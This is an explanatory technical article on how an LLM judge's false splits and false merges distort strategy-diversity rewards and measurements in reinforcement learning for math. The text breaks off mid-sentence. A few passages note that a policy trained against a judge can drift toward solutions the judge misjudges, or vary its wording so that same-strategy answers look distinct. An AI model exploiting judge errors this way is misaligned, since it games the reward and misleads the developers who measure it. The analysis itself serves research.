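# How judge errors bias counts of distinct solution strategies in diversity rewards

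## What does a strategy judge do, and how does its verdict become a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to make large language models better at mathematics. The model in training (the policy) writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts with right answers more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have added a reward for variety, which is higher when the policy's correct attempts solve the problem in different ways. A program can rarely determine whether two solutions rest on the same idea, so these methods use a second language model, the judge, to decide. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the reward.

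A solution's strategy is the main idea it uses to reach its answer, regardless of wording, notation or order of steps. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as an example. Two solutions that apply the quadratic formula share a strategy, even if one writes out x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 and simplifies step by step while the other goes straight to x = (5 ± 1)/2. A solution that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) finds the same roots by a different strategy.

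The boundary between strategies is partly a convention. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which calls strategies "approaches", counts two correct solutions as different if they differ meaningfully in at least one of the mathematical tools, the way of setting up the problem, or the viewpoint (such as coordinate versus classical geometry). Hu and colleagues' prompt for mathematics separates solutions only when their overall strategies have nothing in common. A shorter prompt in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) tells the judge to group solutions that share a core idea or a way of breaking up the problem, and to ignore notation, order of computation, checking and level of detail. Judges that faithfully follow different prompts could disagree about the same pair of solutions, so a judge's error rate only makes sense against some reference, such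 as labels from people who worked from a written definition.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define strategies by how solutions respond to training rather than by what they mean. Two solutions share a strategy when an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and both respond in nearly the same way to updates from the other solutions in the sample. This definition overlaps with method labels assigned by a language model. On a set of mathematics problems, pairs with the same label reinforced each other much more than pairs with different labels. But the training-based definition requires gradients for every solution, which Huang and colleagues consider impractical to track during training, whereas a judge needs only the text.

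### Partitions, false splits and false merges

The judge usually returns a partition, which puts each solution in exactly one group (cluster). Hu and colleagues give the judge all attempts at a problem in one query and let it explain its grouping in prose. Two more model calls then turn the prose into a list with one cluster number per solution. Lee and colleagues split long lists of solutions into chunks of at most eight, cluster each chunk, and then cluster one representative from each resulting group. Each solution joins its representative's final cluster, so a wrong verdict on two representatives can misplace many solutions.

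Other systems compare two solutions at a time. These judgments can be inconsistent, because a classifier may match A with B and B with C but still find A and C different. Huang and colleagues' similarity measure is also not transitive. Without transitivity, pairwise judgments don't by themselves partition the solutions, so the system needs another rule to decide whether A, B and C form one cluster or two.

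Suppose the policy has produced five correct solutions to the quadratic. Solutions 1 and 2 use the formula, 3 and 4 use factoring, and 5 completes the square. This example counts completing the square as a separate strategy, though a judge might well group 5 with 1 and 2 because the formula can be derived that way. Of the ten pairs of solutions, two (1–2 and 3–4) share a strategy and the other eight do not.

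The judge makes a false split when it labels two solutions "different" though they use the same strategy. The false split rate, s, is the share of same-strategy pairs that it labels "different". The judge makes a false merge when it labels two solutions "same" though they use different strategies. The false merge rate, m, is the share of different-strategy pairs that it labels "same". In this invented example, the two rates are:

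| Judge's partition | What went wrong | s | m | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} {3, 4} {5} | nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| {1} {2} {3, 4} {5} | 1 and 2 apart | 1/2 | 0 | 4 |
| {1, 2, 5} {3, 4} | 5 joined to 1 and 2 | 0 | 2/8 | 2 |
| {1} {2, 5} {3, 4} | 2 taken from 1 and joined to 5 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3 |

Misplacing solution 5 makes two pairs wrong, because a partition that puts 5 with 1 must also put it with 2. In the last row, the judge has made an error of each kind, and the count is still correct. But solution 1 is now a singleton, a cluster with one member, so a reward for rare strategies would treat it as rare.

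### Why developers reward variety

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains only on checkable answers, gives every correct solution the same reward. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* why this tends to leave one solution dominant. The policy learns from its own samples, so a solution with a small early lead is sampled and reinforced more often, and its lead grows. A solution that has become rare is rarely sampled, so training has little chance to bring it back. They attribute the dominance to this loop, since equal rewards alone favor no solution.

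ModeBench measures this effect using tasks in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which of the possible solutions it is, so judge errors can't explain the result. In 14 of 15 comparisons, covering five kinds of task and three training objectives, training Qwen2.5-3B lowered the chance that two correct responses to the same problem would differ. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way; after one of the training methods, it did so for as few as 22. In some tasks, such as graph coloring, different solutions are different valid answers rather than different routes to the same answer, so that part of the evidence applies to strategies only by analogy.

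Narrowing matters most when someone samples many attempts and needs only one to succeed. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained by RLVR beat their untrained base models at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed one model through a long run in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the training data, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They caution that pass@256 can fall even as a model gains new abilities, because some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training.

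Pass@k counts solved problems, so a policy with one reliable strategy can score well on it. To test the value of variety more directly, Lee and colleagues prompted models with different solution plans and assembled candidate sets that differed only in how many approaches they covered, with equal size and equal expected quality per solution. Sets with more approaches did better on pass@k, and also when a majority vote or a scoring model picked the final answer.

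### From a group of attempts to an advantage

Many diversity rewards build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy samples a group of attempts, or rollouts. Each rollout i receives a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts it into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage sets how strongly. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't have to train that network.

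Suppose a group contains the five correct solutions above and three wrong attempts, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of about 0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. A solution that completes the square gets the same advantage as one that uses the formula. If all eight rollouts were correct, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

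### Two ways to reward a rare strategy

Uniqueness-Aware RL, the method of Hu and colleagues from January 2026, leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage:

advantage = (1 / fᵢ^α) × (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here fᵢ is the size of the cluster in which the judge placed rollout i, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0, the method is ordinary GRPO.

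Cluster size here includes wrong rollouts. If the three wrong attempts all misapply the quadratic formula, that cluster has five members. With α = 1, the advantage drops to about 0.15 for the two correct formula solutions and 0.39 for the two that factor, while the one that completes the square stays at 0.77. If the judge then mistakenly puts solution 1 in its own cluster, its advantage rises fivefold, from 0.15 to 0.77, although only its write-up is different. If the judge instead groups solution 5 with the formula solutions, the advantage of the one rare strategy in the group falls from 0.77 to 0.13.

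The weight also shrinks penalties, so a wrong attempt in a cluster of five is penalized only a fifth as much as a wrong attempt at a rare strategy. A group in which every rollout is correct still provides no training signal, because its advantages are zero whatever the weights.

DARLING, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, published in September 2025, works with pairs. The diversity of response yᵢ among n responses is its average distance from the others:

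Div(yᵢ) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

The distance d is 1 if the judge finds the two responses not equivalent and 0 if it finds them equivalent. (The paper's text equates d with a classifier that outputs 1 for equivalent responses, but its worked example follows the definition given here. Of four jokes about programming, the two that share a pun score 2/3 and the other two score 3/3.) DARLING rescales this diversity to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the ordinary quality reward. The advantage is the resulting reward minus the group mean. Li and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation because it magnifies small, noisy differences between rewards. For mathematics, their judge is a small classifier trained on verdicts from a larger language model.

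Among the five correct solutions alone, without rescaling, solutions 1 to 4 each have a Div of 3/4 because they differ from three of the other four, and solution 5 has a Div of 1. The average is 0.8, which matches the eight of ten pairs that use different strategies. Averaging Div over the whole group always gives the share of pairs that the judge labels different, called the pair share, D, below. If the judge wrongly labels solutions 1 and 2 as different, both their scores rise from 3/4 to 1 and the average rises to 0.9.

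Because DARLING changes the reward before subtracting the mean, a group of solutions that are all correct still produces a training signal here. The solution that completes the square has an advantage of +0.2 and the other four have −0.05 each, so training makes those four slightly less likely even though they are correct.

### Why the rewards add up to the count

One reward ties the judge's count to training exactly. Give each correct rollout 1/n, where n is the number of correct rollouts in its cluster, and give wrong rollouts nothing. A cluster with n correct members then holds n rewards of 1/n, which add up to 1. Every cluster contributes 1, whatever its size, so the rewards for a problem sum to K, the number of clusters among its correct solutions:

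Σ (1/nᵢ) over correct rollouts = Σ (n × 1/n) over clusters = K

For the true partition in the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 3. If the judge splits solutions 1 and 2, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 4. If it instead merges solution 5 into the formula cluster, the sum is 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 2. The sum equals the number of clusters the judge reports, regardless of the true number of strategies.

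Lee and colleagues trained a policy with this reward, which they call Linear, as a bonus on top of the reward for correctness. If the bonus has weight β, C correct rollouts in K clusters earn C + βK in total, and a false split that creates one extra cluster adds β to that total. They also tried a reward of 1/√n for each rollout in a cluster of size n. Each cluster then contributes √n, so the sum depends on how evenly the solutions are spread over the clusters as well as on the number of clusters. Splitting a cluster still raises the total, and merging two lowers it.

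Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, put the count directly into the reward. They score a set of rollouts by its average correctness times the number of distinct clusters in it, divided by the size of the set. For comparison, they also trained with a per-rollout bonus of (N/size − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of rollouts and size is that of the rollout's cluster. Summed over the group, this bonus is N(K − 1)/(N − 1), where K is here the number of clusters among all rollouts, so it is also linear in the count. Uniqueness-Aware RL fits this pattern only loosely. With α = 1, its weights sum to the number of clusters, but those clusters include wrong rollouts, and the weights multiply advantages instead of rewards.

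The identity concerns the total reward for a problem, but GRPO uses each rollout's share of that total, which does not match what the rollout adds to the count. For example, a fifth solution by the quadratic formula adds no new strategy, but under the 1/n reward it receives 1/5 and lowers the reward of the other four from 1/4 to 1/5. If the judge mistakes it for a new strategy, it receives 1.

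## How often do judges split or merge strategies wrongly?

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Lee and colleagues used 80 pairs of correct solutions, four pairs for each of 20 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Seventeen graduate students with degrees in engineering-related fields decided whether the two solutions in a pair used the same approach. Each pair received independent labels from two of them.

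The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. They agreed on 91% of pairs in intermediate algebra, but on only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. These percentages are possible only if 11 of the problems were in algebra and 9 in the other two subjects, so 12 of the 16 disputed pairs must come from those 9 problems. Lee and colleagues settled the disputed pairs themselves, and the resulting 80 labels became the reference for testing judges.

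Their main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, matched the reference on 85% of all pairs and on 62 of the 64 undisputed ones. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85% overall, but only 89.1% on the undisputed pairs. Subtraction gives each judge's record on the disputed pairs:

| Verdicts that match the reference | 64 undisputed pairs | 16 disputed pairs | All 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
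| Average annotator | 64 | 8 | 72 (90%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 6 | 68 (85%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 11 | 68 (85%) |

The annotators' row follows from the study's design. When two annotators agree, both match the reference, and when they disagree, exactly one does. Since they agree 80% of the time, an average annotator matches the reference 90% of the time, slightly more often than either judge. This comparison favors the annotators somewhat, because their own labels went into the reference. Lee and colleagues describe the judge's 85% agreement with the reference as comparable to the annotators' 80% agreement with each other, but these figures measure different things.

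GPT-5.2 matched the reference on about 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, fewer than the 8 expected from coin flips. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from 18% to 61%. Although GPT-5.2 and Claude made the same number of errors overall, they gave opposite verdicts on at least 10 of the 80 pairs. Claude made at least five errors on undisputed pairs that GPT-5.2 did not make, and GPT-5.2 made at least five on disputed pairs that Claude did not.

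If the 80 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 85% would run from about 76% to 91%. But each problem supplies four pairs, and a judge that misunderstands a problem may get several of them wrong. In the extreme case, where the four verdicts on a problem are always right or wrong together, the test amounts to 20 observations and the interval widens to 64%–95%.

The test was also probably easier for the judge than training would be. Lee and colleagues removed solutions with faulty intermediate reasoning, whereas a training program usually checks only the final answer. They kept a problem only if they could form two pairs of solutions they considered the same and two they considered different. The solutions came from models that had never trained against the judge, while a policy trained against it can drift toward solutions that it misjudges.

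### Why agreement does not reveal s and m

Agreement combines the two kinds of error in one number:

agreement = P × (1 − s) + (1 − P) × (1 − m)

Here P is the share of pairs that truly use the same strategy. Lee and colleagues balanced their set using their own provisional labels, which the annotators did not see, so about 40 pairs share a strategy and about 40 do not. They do not report how many of the judge's 12 errors were splits and how many were merges, so we know only that 40s + 40m = 12, or s + m = 0.30.

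If all 12 errors are false splits, s is 30% and m is zero. If all 12 are false merges, s is zero and m is 30%. If there are six of each, both rates are 15%. The judge would score 85% in each case, but it would overstate variety in the first and understate it in the second.

A judge's agreement rate also depends on how many of the pairs share a strategy. Suppose training has narrowed a policy so far that 90% of its solution pairs do. The judge that only splits would agree with the reference on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 73% of pairs, and the judge that only merges would agree on 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 97%. The judges' error rates are the same as before, so an agreement rate from a balanced test set is a poor guide to agreement on another policy's solutions.

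The range is narrower for the 64 undisputed pairs. If half of them share a strategy, each of GPT-5.2's error rates is at most about 6%, based on its two errors, and each of Claude's is at most about 22%, based on its seven. Counting false splits and false merges separately would remove the ambiguity, but estimates from 40 pairs of each kind would still be imprecise. For example, six false splits among 40 same-strategy pairs would put s anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

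### Matching solutions to a list of strategies

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on a different task. Their coders matched each solution to a list of known strategies for the problem, or marked it as new, instead of comparing two solutions. The lists contain 217 strategies for 80 problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME. The strategies come from human solutions on the website Art of Problem Solving.

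To build the lists, two pairs of human coders worked independently on 30 of the problems. Yang and colleagues matched up the coders' different names for strategies, then compared their decisions about whether each strategy was present. The coders agreed on 93.3% of these 180 decisions. One pair agreed on 96.9% and the other on 89.3%, so even with the same instructions, agreement varied with the people and problems involved.

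The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two coders would agree if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human coders agreed 93.3% of the time and had a kappa of 0.865, which implies chance agreement of about 51%: (0.933 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.865.

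Raw agreement can be high just because one label is much more common than the others. Yang and colleagues also had two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-flash, decide whether each solution was mathematically valid. They agreed on 93.9% of solutions, slightly more than the human coders did on strategies, but their kappa was only 0.651. These figures imply that the AI coders would agree on about 82% of solutions by chance, as happens when both call roughly nine in ten valid.

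The AI coders agreed on which strategy a solution used for 85.4% of 924 solutions (kappa 0.805). Chance agreement is lower here, about 25%, because there are more than two possible labels. People then reviewed 261 solutions on which the AI coders had agreed, and chose the same strategy for 84.7% of them (kappa 0.793). In the other 40 or so, a person disagreed with two models from different companies, so a second model's agreement is limited evidence that a verdict is right.

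Balanced labels make chance agreement about 50% in Lee and colleagues' test, so the estimated kappa is roughly 0.6 for the annotators and 0.7 for either judge against the reference. The annotators' kappa would be about 0.8 in algebra but only about 0.33 in geometry and in counting and probability. Yang and colleagues' figure for people may be higher partly because lining up the names before scoring could have settled some disagreements about where one strategy ends and another begins.

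Agreement on labels also differs from agreement on pairs. Suppose a coder gives each solution the right label with probability 0.85, independently of the others. Two solutions that share a strategy both receive the right label with probability 0.85², or about 0.72. The coder would separate about 28% of same-strategy pairs, or somewhat fewer if both solutions sometimes receive the same wrong label.

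### The judges that set training rewards

There is less evidence about the judges used to compute rewards. Li and colleagues report that DARLING's mathematics classifier was 89% accurate on 200 held-out examples. The labels for those examples came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the larger model whose judgments the classifier was trained to reproduce. The 89% therefore measures agreement with that model, which could itself be wrong.

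If the larger model matched people on 85% of pairs, a figure assumed here for illustration, the classifier could match them on anywhere from 74% to 96%. The figure would be 74% if every copying error made a correct verdict wrong, and 96% if every copying error made a wrong verdict correct. If the classifier's copying errors were unrelated to the larger model's errors, it would match people on about 77%.

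Human labels exist for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. NoveltyBench, which tests whether models give distinct answers to the same prompt, includes human verdicts on whether two responses are equivalent, for 1,100 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a new classifier on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on the other 100. It agreed with the human labels on 78% of them, compared with 79% for NoveltyBench's original classifier. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, when prompted with the same question, agreed less often than either classifier. These figures concern whether two responses convey the same content, so they apply only loosely to mathematical strategies.

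Hu and colleagues give no error rate for the judge in Uniqueness-Aware RL. They used a larger model from the same family as the policy, such as Qwen2.5-72B for a 7-billion-parameter policy. They acknowledge that the judge may group solutions wrongly when strategies overlap or are ambiguous. In a separate evaluation on 20 AIME problems, people matched the policy's solutions to known human methods to compare policies before and after training, but this did not test the judge's clusters.

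Lee and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 against human judgments but used neither to set rewards, because querying a proprietary model throughout training is costly. They instead gave the same clustering task to an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They report no human check of that judge, so its s and m are unknown.

Average strategy counts give some indirect evidence of how Qwen compares with the other judges. Qwen found an average of 2.03 strategies among 16 correct solutions from the untrained policy, compared with 2.13 for Claude and 2.30 for GPT-5.2. Qwen therefore drew the coarsest distinctions on those solutions, but it counted more strategies than GPT-5.2 for a policy trained on Qwen's verdicts. The order of GPT-5.2 and Claude also reversed for a policy trained with a reward for differences in wording, where GPT-5.2 counted 1.52 strategies and Claude 1.76. Because their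 order depended on the policy, a fixed correction for "strict" or "lenient" judges would not have removed the discrepancy between them.

### How the prompt shifts the errors

In early trials, Lee and colleagues asked the judge to cluster solutions by approach with little other guidance. It often separated solutions that used the same idea but differed in notation, formatting or verification steps, or that were equivalent reformulations. To reduce these false splits, they told the judge to ignore such differences and to merge whenever a distinction was ambiguous, weakly supported or mostly about presentation. The final instruction has the judge review every pair of groups and merge those that differ only in execution.

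They developed this wording on a separate set of solutions, so the 80 labeled pairs remained a fair test. But they do not report how many false splits the new wording removed or how many false merges it added.

The judge and the annotators were given the same criteria, but only the judge was told to merge in doubtful cases. It should therefore lean toward "same" on borderline pairs, while an annotator might go either way. This is a reason to suspect that many of GPT-5.2's ten errors on disputed pairs were false merges, though the published figures can't confirm it. If all ten were, m would be at least 25%.

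Other prompts put the boundary elsewhere. If the reference is the main idea of a solution, the wording suggests which error each judge is more likely to make:

| Prompt | When it separates two solutions | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, for labeling mathematics pairs | Different methods, key reasoning or concepts; also the same general approach with meaningfully different crucial steps | False split |
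| Lee and colleagues, final version | Only for a substantial, central difference; merge if in doubt | False merge |
| Hu and colleagues, for mathematics | Only when overall strategies are completely distinct | False merge |

A triangle problem from Lee and colleagues' paper shows how much the wording of a judge's prompt can matter. The task is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. All six printed solutions use the angle bisector theorem to divide the side of length 9 into parts of 5 and 4. Four then apply a formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. A judge would have good grounds to report three strategies under Li and colleagues' prompt, but could reasonably report one under Hu and colleagues' prompt.

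However, a prompt's wording does not fully determine whether a judge errs toward splitting or merging. Lee and colleagues used another prompt to select problems that allow at least three distinct approaches. They instructed GPT-5.2 to treat different interpretations as different approaches even when they compute the same quantity, which should encourage splitting. They also instructed it to assign only one approach to problems with a single standard method.

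On 50 problems with human labels, 96% of the problems this judge accepted were suitable according to the labels (precision), and it accepted 87% of the suitable ones (recall). These rates imply that it missed about four suitable problems for every unsuitable one it accepted, so it more often found too few approaches than too many. The rule about simple problems may explain this, but the judge was also comparing short plans, which leave out much of the detail that can make two full solutions look different.

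### Mistakes, or different boundaries?

Some apparent errors may be disagreements about granularity, meaning how fine a difference makes two strategies distinct, even when the judge has understood every solution. The triangle problem is an extreme example, with six solutions that form 15 pairs. If the three ways of finishing count as three strategies, 6 pairs share a strategy and 9 do not, so a judge that puts all six solutions in one cluster has a false merge rate of 100% (9/9). If the shared first step counts as the strategy instead, the same judge makes no errors, and a judge that reports the three clusters has a false split rate of 60% (9/15).

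Careful human coding does not remove this problem. One question in Yang and colleagues' set asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. The listed casework strategy considers each possible color of the unused cube in turn. GPT-5.4 instead started with every possible coloring and subtracted those that use too many cubes of one color. The coders assigned this solution to casework, but another reader might well call it a separate strategy.

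Yang and colleagues distinguished strategies more finely for a problem in number theory. Two of the strategies listed for it turn a solution modulo 17 into a solution modulo 17². One expands (a + 17k)⁴ directly, and the other applies Hensel's lemma, a general theorem that yields the same calculation. Strategies are defined separately for each problem, so this finer distinction doesn't contradict the coarser one. But a judge with one general prompt would have difficulty reproducing both.

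If a judge's errors came only from granularity, most should be on pairs that people also disagree about. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern, with 10 of its 12 errors on the 16 disputed pairs, but Claude Sonnet 5 made 7 of its 12 errors on pairs that both annotators labeled the same way.

Even those seven may not be plain mistakes, because two labels per pair are too few to reveal every ambiguous case. If each annotator's choice on a borderline pair is a coin flip, the two will agree half the time. The 16 disputed pairs would then imply about 16 more borderline pairs among the 64 on which the annotators agreed, more than enough to account for Claude's seven errors. Labeling each pair with ten annotators could distinguish the two explanations, because they would tend to divide fairly evenly on a borderline pair but mostly agree on one the judge had misread.

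## How do the two errors change the share of pairs judged different?

The simplest measure of a policy's variety is the pair share D, the fraction of pairs of correct solutions that use different strategies. An evaluator who relies on a judge sees only the observed share, the fraction of pairs the judge labels different. The gap between the observed share and D depends on s, m and D itself.

Each pair falls into one of four cells, according to whether its strategies really differ and what the judge decides. The table gives each cell as a share of all pairs, with values for an invented case in which D = 0.2, s = 0.1 and m = 0.1:

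| | Judge says "same" | Judge says "different" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strategy | (1 − s)(1 − D) = 0.72 | s(1 − D) = 0.08 | 1 − D = 0.80 |
| Different strategies | mD = 0.02 | (1 − m)D = 0.18 | D = 0.20 |
| Total | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1 |

The observed share is the total of the "different" column, which contains the false splits and the real differences that the judge recognizes:

observed share = s(1 − D) + (1 − m)D
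= s − sD + D − mD
= s + (1 − s − m)D

The formula is exact if s and m are the judge's actual error rates on these pairs. If they come from a separate test, the formula gives the expected share, provided the judge errs at the same rates on the new solutions. Errors on different pairs don't have to be independent, which is important because a judge that misplaces one solution often gets several pairs wrong at once.

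The formula comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the test's sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative). Here, pairs of solutions replace people and "different strategies" replaces the disease, so sensitivity is 1 − m and specificity is 1 − s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the formula to language models that grade answers, and invert it to estimate the true share from the observed one.

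### A floor and a ceiling

A policy that always uses one strategy has D = 0, but its expected observed share is s. False merges can't lower this share, because there are no real differences for the judge to miss. With s = 0.1, the expected share is the same as a perfect judge would give a set of 20 solutions where 19 share a strategy and one differs (19 of 190 pairs). A policy whose solutions all use different strategies has an expected observed share of 1 − m.

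False positives put the same floor under prevalence estimates from medical tests. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, a test of this kind had wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people, so about 3% of people would test positive even in a population with no HIV. After correction, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%, which implies that about seven of the 12 positive results were false. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people.

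### When the errors cancel

The observed share equals D only when the false splits and false merges are equally numerous:

s(1 − D) = mD

In the quadratic example, the judge that separated solution 2 from solution 1 and grouped it with solution 5 met this condition. With s = 1/2, m = 1/8 and D = 0.8, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is the correct share.

Equal error rates don't generally produce equal numbers of errors. At D = 0.2, there are four same-strategy pairs for every pair that differs, so it takes a 40% false merge rate to offset a 10% false split rate. Below a D of about 0.09, even a 100% false merge rate would not offset a 10% false split rate.

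For fixed s and m, the errors cancel at only one level of diversity, D = s/(s + m). The judge overstates variety below that level and understates it above. Suppose a policy narrows during training, so that D falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while s and m both stay at 0.1. The observed share falls from 0.58 to 0.26, a decline one fifth smaller than the true one.

The human-labeled test of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 put s + m at about 0.30 for each judge but left the division between the two errors unknown. That leaves a wide range of possible observed shares, particularly for a narrow policy:

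| Possible error rates | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.30, m = 0 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| s = 0.15, m = 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| s = 0, m = 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

At D = 0.1, a judge that only splits would report more than five times as much variety as one that only merges.

### Equal error rates shrink differences

Although the levels in the table vary widely, the differences between columns do not. Each judge reports a gap of 0.28 between a policy with D = 0.1 and one with D = 0.5, when the true gap is 0.40. If a judge has the same s and m on policies A and B, subtracting one observed share from the other removes the floor:

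observed gap = (1 − s − m)(D_A − D_B)

Statisticians call the factor 1 − s − m Youden's J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses it to measure how much of a real difference between two models remains in a judge's scores. On a balanced test set, J is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 85% agreement gives J = 0.70 regardless of how the errors are split between s and m. The agreement rate is therefore quite informative about comparisons between policies, as long as both face the same error rates, even though it gives little information about the level of diversity.

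Policies stay in the same order while s + m is below 1, but a smaller gap between them is harder to distinguish from chance. If the random variation in the scores stays the same, detecting a gap that has shrunk to 70% of its true size takes about twice as many problems (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

When s + m equals 1, every policy has the same expected score. For example, a judge that ignores the solutions and says "different" 30% of the time has s = 0.3 and m = 0.7, so the expected score is 0.3 for every policy. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which here means that s + m must be below 1. If s + m were above 1, the judge would rank the policies in reverse order.

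### Unequal error rates can reverse the order

A judge that performs far better than chance can still rank two policies wrongly if its error rates differ between them. In this invented example, policy A is more varied than policy B, and the judge falsely merges 10% of different-strategy pairs for both. But it falsely splits 5% of A's same-strategy pairs and 20% of B's. For 1,000 pairs from each policy, the expected results are:

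| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True pair share, D | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| False splits | 35 of 700 same-strategy pairs | 160 of 800 same-strategy pairs |
| Real differences recognized | 270 of 300 | 180 of 200 |
| Observed share | 0.305 | 0.340 |

B scores higher than A even though a third fewer of its pairs really differ. With the other rates unchanged, B overtakes A once the judge splits about 16% of B's same-strategy pairs, so a false split rate below 20% is enough.

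Fiedler documents a reversal of this kind in judgments of correctness. Two models answered biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, and a judge read their reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, to decide whether it led to the right answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8% correctly. Mistral Large, as the judge, scored Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%, which turned Gemma's lead of 4.8 percentage points into a deficit of 12.7. The main reason was that Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses in a labeled sample but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

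A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Gemma 3 behind, by 11.5 points. For both judges, the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Agreement between judges and a narrow interval therefore don't guarantee the right order when one model's responses are harder for both judges to assess. The same formula covers these reversals, which came mostly from missed correct answers, and the reversal in the invented example, which comes from false splits.

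Much less distortion can reverse a close comparison. On mathematics questions the models were almost tied, at 73.8% for Gemma 3 and 73.5% for Qwen, but Mistral Large's judgments put Gemma 4.6 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

### Why wording could raise s for one policy

The false split rate depends on the solutions as well as the judge. If a policy changes its notation, layout and level of detail from one attempt to the next, more of its same-strategy pairs will look different to the judge than if it writes every factoring solution in nearly the same words.

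Lee and colleagues show that wording can strongly affect simpler measures of difference. They rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for instance by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes pushed same-approach pairs farther apart than original pairs with different approaches, both on a measure based on shared word pairs and on one that compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. A language model that reads both solutions should be less likely to mistake rewording for a different approach, though Lee and colleagues' judge was prone to this mistake with their first prompts.

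Training can produce this kind of variation. Lee and colleagues studied DIVER, one version of which rewards correct solutions for sharing little text with the other attempts. Between training steps 25 and 100, textual diversity rose, and 80.6% of the increase came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach. Training can therefore make same-strategy pairs look less alike in one policy without affecting a second policy trained without that reward. Lee and colleagues measured text distance and don't report s for each policy, so their result doesn't show that the judge's false split rate rose.

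Their method for dividing up the increase also works for a judge's verdicts. It treats average text distance as a weighted mean of the distance within approaches and the distance between them. If we count a "same" verdict as a distance of 0 and a "different" verdict as 1, the average distance is s within approaches and 1 − m between them, and the weighted mean is the formula for the observed share.

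Suppose that policy A in the invented example turned into policy B during training. The observed share would rise by 0.035, which has two components:

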